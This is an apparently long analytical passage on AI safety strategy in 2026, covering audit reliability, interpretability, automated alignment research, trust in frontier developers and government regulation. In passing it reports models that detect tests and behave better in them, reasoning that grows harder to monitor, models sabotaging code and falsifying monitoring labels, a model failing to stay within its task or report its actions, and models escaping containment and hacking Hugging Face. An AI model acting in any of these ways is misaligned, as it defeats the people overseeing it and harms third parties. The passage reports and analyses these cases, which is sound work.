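In defence of the first premise, Anthropic argued that to escape detection, a model would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal activity, and recognise which opportunities to do harm were real. Anthropic had also seen essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the known cases would not include a fault that every test missed.

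Detection has since become harder using models' written reasoning but easier using their internal activity. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

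Models that recognise tests don't always behave better in them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes models that often try to work out the purpose of a test. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

Almost everyone in this debate would agree that training can go wrong, although Garriga-Alonso might doubt that this calls for much extra work. People disagree more about whether existing methods can align human-level AI. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that developers had "not yet failed badly at alignment". That claim is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face, but the plan's supporters can answer that people caught the fault while the damage was still small, as the plan intends.

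A simple calculation shows how much the audits depend on alignment being fairly easy. Suppose that the audits catch 99% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that developers retrain until a model passes.

| Chance that one training attempt produces an aligned model | Average number of attempts until one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
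| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The same audits are excellent in the first row and little better than a coin toss in the last. The true results could be worse, because each round of retraining may favour models that evade the audits. Anthropic thinks a full set of excellent, varied audits might keep working for thousands of rounds, but that two or three audits could fail after a handful. Someone who accepts the plan should therefore fund new kinds of audit as well as improvements to existing ones.

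Recent work challenges the pessimism about theory more directly than it challenges the other premises. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of the units examined in one language model have a single main function, which would make such models far easier to understand than researchers had thought. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), calls this an important advance but doesn't expect it to solve interpretability soon, let alone alignment. Meanwhile, leading interpretability researchers have become more pragmatic. Anthropic's team now focuses on work that could help within 18 months, and Nanda describes a similar change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

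Anthropic concedes that the plan will probably start to fail once AI is substantially superhuman. Existing methods may no longer align such systems, and the systems may evade audits in ways no human tester imagined. Anthropic hopes that by then well-aligned AIs will be able to help with the research.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

This hope is older than the bumpers plan. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike described OpenAI's plan to train a roughly human-level alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike now leads Anthropic's alignment science team.

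Automating alignment research is attractive because people would only have to align AI about as capable as they are, and they can still check much of that AI's work. Many copies of it could then work at once on aligning more capable AI. Part of this has already happened. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a system in which Claude searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps whatever works. The system improved scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on, without making the models less capable.

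Sceptics doubt that people can trust an AI that does alignment research. Anthropic shares the worry, since a misaligned system could sabotage the research or secretly do poor work. Its alignment blog lists case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels used to monitor AI. Even an honest AI researcher might help less with alignment than with making AI more capable, because the hardest alignment questions are unlike the well-specified tasks on which METR found faster progress. MIRI's researchers want to stop before this stage, partly because AI that can automate alignment research can probably also speed up the development of superintelligence.

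The two sides of this dispute would fund different work. People who expect automation to succeed should fund methods to align and monitor automated researchers, computing power for them, and ways to check their results. People who expect it to fail have more reason to campaign for a halt before companies reach that point, or to fund theoretical work by humans. If automation would succeed, halting too early would give up help that could have made alignment easier, but if it would fail, waiting for that help could use up the time in which a halt was still possible.

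The August result doesn't settle the matter, because each improvement was measured on the benchmark for the fault Claude was trying to fix. Kutasov's team had already found that training on a test can improve the score without making a model much better elsewhere. Automated research would provide stronger evidence if it improved behaviour in audits the system had never seen, especially if outsiders hid faults in the models beforehand and checked whether the system found them.

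## Whether frontier developers can be trusted as partners

Most of the alignment methods in the previous section reduce risk only if a frontier developer adopts them, so anyone who funds a new training method or audit is also betting on the companies that would use it. Trust in a company depends on four questions, and a person can reasonably answer yes to one and no to another:

- **Sincerity:** do the leaders mean what they say about safety?
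- **Competence:** can the company do what its leaders intend?
- **Competition:** can the company afford to be careful when its rivals may not be?
- **Verification:** can outsiders check what it does?

Projects differ in which of these answers they need.

| Project | Depends most on | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research for companies to adopt | Sincerity, competence, competition | The company ignores the method or applies it badly |
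| Safety staff inside companies | Sincerity, competition | Leaders overrule them |
| Voluntary commitments | Sincerity, competition | The company rewrites them |
| Outside audits | Verification | Auditors see only what the company shows them |
| Whistleblower protection | Verification | Employees know too little to report anything |
| Corporate campaigns | Competition, verification | The company refuses, or makes a promise nobody can check |
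| Binding law | Competence, verification | Companies break the law by accident, or unnoticed |

People who doubt developers' sincerity have more reason to favour the projects in the lower half of the table, and whistleblower protection is most useful when leaders have something to hide. People who worry about competition have particular reason to favour law, because a law can bind every company at once. Doubts about competence are harder to act on, because no law or campaign can make a careless company skilled, although a law can require it to stop.

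### The case for partnership

Holden Karnofsky made an influential case for partnership in 2023. One of the four kinds of work he recommended was helping "successful-but-careful" AI projects, meaning companies that keep up with their competitors but care more about alignment. With a lead of several months, such a company could set early human-level systems to work on alignment. If that failed, it could use them to demonstrate the danger convincingly.

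Karnofsky thought one company could easily have little effect on the overall pace of AI. He argued that most people pushing AI forward hardly cared about existential risk, so they would carry on whether or not careful people joined in. But he called this the trickiest of his four recommendations and the one with the worst downside. He knew no failsafe way to judge a company's leaders, because until AI is truly dangerous they can always argue for moving fast now to do good later.

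Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader replied that the amount mattered, since tens of billions of dollars would be a much stronger influence than one billion, but Karnofsky declined to say how much she owned. He joined Anthropic in 2025.

In 2023 people mainly asked whether a careful company could keep up with its competitors. Anthropic has kept up, and Claude now does some alignment research, as Karnofsky hoped. The dispute is now about what such a company does once it is among the leaders and its own AI is speeding up its work.

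Partnership still has the advantages he described. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before anyone outside sees them, so an outside researcher may be studying outdated problems. A company can also adopt a new method within weeks, while a law may take years. Because only a few companies build the most capable systems, a change at one of them affects a large share of the danger.

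All these advantages depend on the company's continued consent. It can withdraw access or drop a method as fast as it adopted it, and it can do nothing about its rivals.

### Objections to helping the companies

Safety work can make AI more capable or easier to sell. For example, training models on people's preferences made them less harmful but also turned them into popular products. Companies have their own reason to pay for such work, so a donor's money adds little, even if the work is harmless. Donors would probably do more good by funding safety work that has no commercial use, such as tests that might delay a release.

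Safety work can also improve a company's reputation. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest public share offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But if Anthropic wanted an endorsement, it took a considerable risk, and METR did contradict one of the company's public statements.

Critics also worry that safety researchers at frontier developers may want their employer to beat its competitors. Contracts limit what these researchers can say about their employer, in some cases for life. Five of the 17 experts McLean interviewed in 2023 and 2024 thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and three thought the AI safety field was too close to these companies. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest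 oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, replied that OpenAI may have done good overall, because ChatGPT made politicians pay attention to AI. Filan accepted that the field needs some people inside the companies and some putting pressure on them from outside, but found the right balance hard to judge. The Summit respondents' support for corporate advocacy suggests that many leaders now want more outside pressure. One respondent wrote that most AI safety fellowships work as internship programmes for the companies, and that this was fine as long as the field did other things too.

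### Promises revised under pressure

The strongest evidence against relying on frontier developers' written promises is that developers have weakened them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to a new model, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

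Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors raced ahead, the argument Karnofsky had warned that leaders could always make.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. The new policy also requires regular public risk reports, which give outsiders something specific to check. But even if the defenders are right, the old pledge was a much weaker assurance than people thought when they cited it as a reason to support Anthropic. Both companies' changes suggest that competition undermines such commitments, and more sincere leaders might have made the same changes.

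### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT, but cancelled the release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task or telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

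This is good evidence that safety staff inside a company can stop a release, even one day before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided what counted as passing. Jain said that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that nobody has reported which two. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed the release by only weeks.

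OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful. Over the summer, two of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, and another had got into an Australian health database. The motive may hardly matter to someone who designs safety tests, as long as the company acts on a bad result. But it affects how long the caution will last, because a company that mainly fears bad publicity will probably become less careful once news coverage of the incidents stops.

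The summer's incidents also raise doubts about competence. OpenAI presumably didn't want its models to attack other companies, and it temporarily stopped training its top models on tasks that use external tools. Cancelling Astra would not have prevented such an attack if OpenAI had kept using the model internally. Jain said the bar was particularly high for models that reach users, but the rogue deployment METR fears would involve agents that companies run themselves.

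### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a test of both how much outsiders can find out and how openly a company reports on itself. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it thought too sensitive. METR never asked to use the unreleased models itself, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

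METR put wide bounds on its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that AI's help with research explains about 80% of the speed-up, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic's redactions left outsiders unable to settle at least one dispute about METR's conclusion. Toby Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in scores. If that happened here, the published scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted.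 Ord and Shlegeris may both be right. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a fair reason to withhold them from competitors, but a weaker one for withholding them from a government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

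### What Anthropic had said in August

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft and to monitor its own AI development closely.

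Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above 2 "seems plausible". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had reached the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and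 the models it expects to build next. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has said only that it is evaluating the implications.

A sceptic can fairly complain that Anthropic's public version left out its doubts on exactly the point that would have triggered new duties. A supporter can answer that people know about the omission only because Anthropic gave METR the private version and let it publish the criticism. Together, these facts suggest that Anthropic's public statements are narrowly accurate but slightly too reassuring. Outsiders can work with such a company if they can see the private figures, and should discount its public reports if they can't.

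The August report also bears on Anthropic's competence. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic had failed to notice the gap earlier, and revised its past assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons because of it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was moderately reassured that the company chose to disclose such mistakes, provided it isn't leaving out the worst ones.

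### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic has given METR access on three different sets of terms. The earliest terms covered a light review of another part of the August report. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the latest terms cover six METR staff who now work inside Anthropic.

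| | What METR sees | What Anthropic controls | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto publication or remove any part | None |
| Assessment of the pace of research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had | Most of the key evidence |
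| Staff inside Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public | Too early to know |

The review with the harshest terms had no redactions, probably because it contained few secrets. As evaluators see more, the company has more to hide, so the evaluators' right to challenge redactions matters more.

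Few evaluators have that right. Anthropic's other partners have narrower access, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Within days Anthropic announced METR's better terms, and one person close to the talks said the company had recently become more open. Publicity may have helped, which would be encouraging for corporate campaigns, but the talks may already have been heading that way.

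METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment from the companies but accepts model access and free usage from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to do its work has some reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR also warned in 2025 that its review methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them. Its criticism of Anthropic shows that it can publish unwelcome findings about a company that cooperates, which is an easier case than a developer that tries to game the review.

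### Differences between developers

Outsiders know less about the other companies. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators as Anthropic has, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Signing such an agreement requires much less of a company than giving six outsiders a desk and a company laptop.

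Independent scorecards allow a rougher comparison. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. It gave xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as people.

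These grades rely heavily on what companies publish, so they measure openness better than competence. OpenAI shared the top grade about seven months before its models hacked Hugging Face. The gap between the top three companies and the rest still helps a funder, because outsiders have few ways to notice if a company that publishes little ignores their research.

On present evidence, Anthropic does best on verification, and the main doubts about it are competition and how fully it reports bad news. OpenAI has shown that it will cancel a release, but its containment failures make competence the greater worry. There is too little evidence about Meta and xAI to be confident on any of the four questions, so joint projects with them should start with access.

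### Does distrust lower the value of all company work?

Suppose a company makes a safety promise that would do 10 units of good if kept, and that an outside audit would catch 80% of breaches. The other figures in this calculation represent three funders' beliefs. All the figures are invented.

| | Chance the company keeps the promise unprompted | Chance it corrects a breach that auditors find | Value of the promise alone | Value the audit adds |
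|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting funder | 90% | 50% | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| Distrustful funder who thinks exposure works | 30% | 50% | 3.0 | 2.80 |
| Distrustful funder who thinks exposure fails | 30% | 5% | 3.0 | 0.28 |

For the second funder, distrust cuts the value of the promise by two thirds but makes the audit seven times as valuable. For the third, distrust lowers the value of both, because the company ignores what the auditors find. So distrust is a reason to move money from unverified to verified work only if somebody can make the company act on the findings.

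Some unverified work may also be worth funding despite distrust of a company, because it serves the company's own interests. Even cynical leaders want to stop thieves from copying their models, so they will probably use good security tools. This reasoning doesn't reassure a funder who fears that the leaders themselves might use AI to seize power. Better security and more obedient models could then strengthen those leaders, and checking that they work would not reduce that risk.

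NDTV reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so the pressure to act on an auditor's findings now comes mostly from employees, customers, investors and the press. These groups can embarrass a company that wants to look careful, but they have less influence over one that doesn't mind looking careless. A funder who expects that public exposure won't change a company's behavior should therefore put campaigns for binding rules ahead of more audits, unless the audits are meant to supply evidence for those campaigns.

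## Whether national governments will act

Anyone who campaigns for a law to bind frontier developers is betting on three separate chances:

- that the measure passes
- that somebody enforces it once it has passed
- that it prevents a catastrophe once somebody enforces it

People who call domestic governance promising or hopeless are judging the product of these chances, and may disagree about only one of them. Suppose a bill would require independent audits of frontier developers. The figures below are invented and assume that a catastrophe would happen without the law. A campaign for the bill raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and extra staff for the regulator raise the chance of enforcement by the same amount.

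| | Passes | Enforced | Works | All three | Gain from the campaign | Gain from the extra staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Doubts it will pass | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Doubts enforcement | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Doubts it would work | 50% | 50% | 4% | 1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

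The sceptics all give the law a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, but they should fund different things because they doubt different steps. The sceptic who doubts that the law will pass has as much reason as the optimist to fund the campaign for it, provided the campaign can still raise the chance of passage by 10 percentage points. The sceptic who doubts that it will be enforced should fund the regulator's staff. The sceptic who doubts that the audits work would gain little from funding either, and might do better to fund research on what auditors should test.

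In practice the chances affect one another, because legislators often weaken a bill to get it passed. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 after the technology industry objected. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, then wrote a narrower one, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The signed law left out the section on outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

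*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans that depend on few conditions. The reason to prefer them is that the chances of independent conditions multiply, so each added condition makes a plan less likely to work. But the number of conditions matters less than how likely they are. Three independent conditions that are each 80% likely have a 51% chance of all holding, which is better than depending on a single condition that is 30% likely.

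### How political will buys lead time

Laws are one product of political will, the readiness of governments or company leaders to make real sacrifices for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans that require progressively less political will. With less political will, developers also have less lead time, which is the time they can spend on safety before competition forces them to move on.

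| Plan | Who supports safety work | Lead time | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Do focused safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then make a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little, if any | Use limited computing power to get research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
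| E | Almost nobody | Little, if any | Build political will |

In a handoff, people pass further work to AI systems they hope they can trust. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

Expected political will affects which work is useful because projects need different amounts of time and support. A safety programme that takes a year of a developer's lead fits only Plans A and B. A method that a company can apply in three months also fits most versions of Plan C. If a funder gives A and B a combined chance of 15% and gives C 35%, the quick method is usable up to 50% of the time. The year-long programme would have to do more than three times as much good to be worth choosing. Someone who expects Plan D has reason to favour work that a few employees can do without their leaders' help.

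Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to improve Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. A funder who thought Plan B was likely would have more reason to prepare the government, for example by training officials who can judge a developer's safety work.

Lead time does little good if nobody uses it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, about a separate proposal called AI 2040, argues that the amount of safety effort matters more than the length of a slowdown. By that measure, six months with half of a company's researchers on safety would be better than a year with a tenth of them. So far companies have given up weeks rather than months, for example when Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI cancelled a release.

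### What seemed obsolete in January 2025

Low expectations of government were already common when Donald Trump returned to the White House. Within days, one AI governance strategist argued that recent events had made many strategies obsolete. The heads of leading companies expected human-level AI within three years, so slower plans had lost much of their value. Many people had assumed there would be another Democratic administration. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reproduced a new kind of reasoning model at low cost, which undermined plans that relied on a large American lead. Companies also seemed likely to keep their best models in-house for longer, where rules about public release wouldn't apply. Existential risk hardly came up in the mainstream debate about AI.

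The strategist therefore expected less from European and British regulation, from a national version of SB 1047 and, in the near term, from appeals to the American left. Better options, in the strategist's view, included jobs at frontier developers, contacts with the Trump administration, and communication aimed at the public or at conservative leaders.

Nearly two years later, Congress still has not passed an equivalent of SB 1047, but existential risk is back in the public debate. The industry's leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, and members of both parties have proposed laws in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

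### Congress and the White House

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bills in Congress that deal directly with catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut their systems down. Neither has become law, and less contentious bills have also moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

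That month, Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed an accord with the leaders of six technology companies, who promised audits as well as controls on their most advanced models. *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the accord is voluntary. The companies say they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that people must manage AI's "bad elements" carefully, but rejected "globalist regulation" and anything else that would stifle the technology (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). So the administration will endorse checks that companies accept, but Plan B would require it to impose burdens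 on them without their agreement.

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections. The strategist had given them about a 70% chance of winning the House and a 20% chance of winning the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

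Trump can still veto the bill. With every member voting, Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto, so the Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted the changes. The election may therefore have produced a stronger bill without making it much more likely to become law.

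### State laws and their enforcement

States have gone further, and the strategist largely overlooked this route. A trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count covers AI bills of every kind, so the rate for bills on catastrophic risk may be quite different.

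Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state their assessments of such risks from models they use internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The last duty addresses the worry that rules about public release would miss the most dangerous models. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law's duties for large developers apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine costs less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

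New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, but the White House has tried to stop other states from following. In February it told Utah's Senate leader that a similar bill was "unfixable", and its opposition stopped the bill, which a state House committee had approved without dissent. That opposition evidently didn't turn Republican voters against the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, who then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5% (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia plans to bring the proposal back in the next session.

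Colorado gave way under similar pressure. It replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The 2024 act mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, so the retreat is better evidence about the regulation of ordinary harms than about the regulation of catastrophic risks.

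The strongest sign that a state will enforce rules on dangerous AI came in November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The suit relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, and asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. That could cost the company far more than SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, but over more familiar harms, such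 as chatbots that hurt children or give dangerous medical advice.

The chance that these laws reduce risk is the least certain of the three. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The law mostly requires companies to disclose information, so it gave California a way to learn about such an incident but little power to prevent one.

### Data centres and the European Union

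Voters have been much more willing to restrict data centres than Congress has been to restrict AI. On 3 November, 41 local measures in ten states proposed such restrictions, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, although one campaign group estimates that the industry outspent its opponents by about 100 to 1 (Capital B, *Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026).

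Campaigners mostly heard concerns about electricity bills, water and pollution. In Ohio, where voters approved 21 of the restrictions, a university pollster found that worries about bills and the power grid were equally common in cities, suburbs and farming areas (FOX 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). A national exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters, but it combined the two subjects, so it doesn't show how many people were voting about AI itself.

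The votes are also a clear example of measures passing with little effect. More than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to add 38 gigawatts by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Local campaigns can defeat a rich industry, but nobody has yet shown that they could do so over a danger that doesn't raise electricity bills.

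An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The delay fits the strategist's low expectations of European regulation, but it is weak evidence about Europe's willingness to regulate the most capable general-purpose models. The postponed duties mostly cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and the Act has separate rules for severe risks from those models.

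### What national security professionals want

The people who would carry out national policy seem more worried than official policy suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security professionals, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. It finished collecting answers on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

The survey asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people by 2050, and how high a risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk above the level they thought society should accept, and another 16% put it in the same range as that level. Together, these groups make up 61% of the 56, or about 34 people, which is fewer than a third of the whole sample.

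Their support for caution was weaker than their worry. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Enemies misusing AI ranked among the top three threats for 72%, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding control to it. Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% wanted some kind of regulatory standard, but the question covered only cyber risks.

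The Institute found respondents through professional networks, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the work, so people already interested in AI risk are probably overrepresented. Even so, their views contrast sharply with official policy, such as the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, in which it wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Respondents also had little confidence in their institutions. They most often named slow responses (59%) and weak legal frameworks (48%) as gaps in defending against AI threats. If they are right, a funder may achieve more by helping to create a capable regulator than by supporting another bill.

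### Can advocacy change political will?

Low political will could make advocacy more or less valuable, depending on how political will responds to advocacy. The table uses invented numbers to show how much one campaign raises the chance that a government acts under three assumptions. In the third column, the campaign multiplies the odds of action by 1.5, and in the last, it removes a tenth of the chance that the government does nothing.

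| Chance of action without the campaign | Will is fixed | Campaign multiplies the odds | Campaign removes a tenth of the resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 points | 2.3 points | 9.5 points |
| 50% | 0 points | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 0 points | 3.1 points | 1.0 points |

If resistance is easiest to reduce where nobody has tried to persuade the government, advocacy is most valuable when political will is low. But if persuasion works best on a government that is already wavering, the same campaign is worth less than a quarter as much when the government has a 5% chance of acting as when it has a 50% chance.

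But low political will also reduces the value of some alternatives to advocacy. Training auditors, for example, loses nine tenths of its value when the chance of mandatory audits falls from 50% to 5%. So under either of the assumptions that let a campaign work, advocacy becomes more valuable relative to projects that need a willing government. It may still become less valuable relative to projects that don't, such as a monitoring tool that a company's own safety team can run. This helps explain how Greenblatt can recommend building political will under Plan E and still want most effort to go to Plans C and D.

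Political will has clearly shifted since January 2025, and campaigns were not the only cause. Warning shots seem to be a large part of the reason for two recent calls for stronger regulation. OpenAI, which had objected to California's SB 53, asked the state to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. The company now wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A bipartisan group of state attorneys general also urged Congress to regulate large AI models, citing recent security incidents and insiders' warnings (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)).

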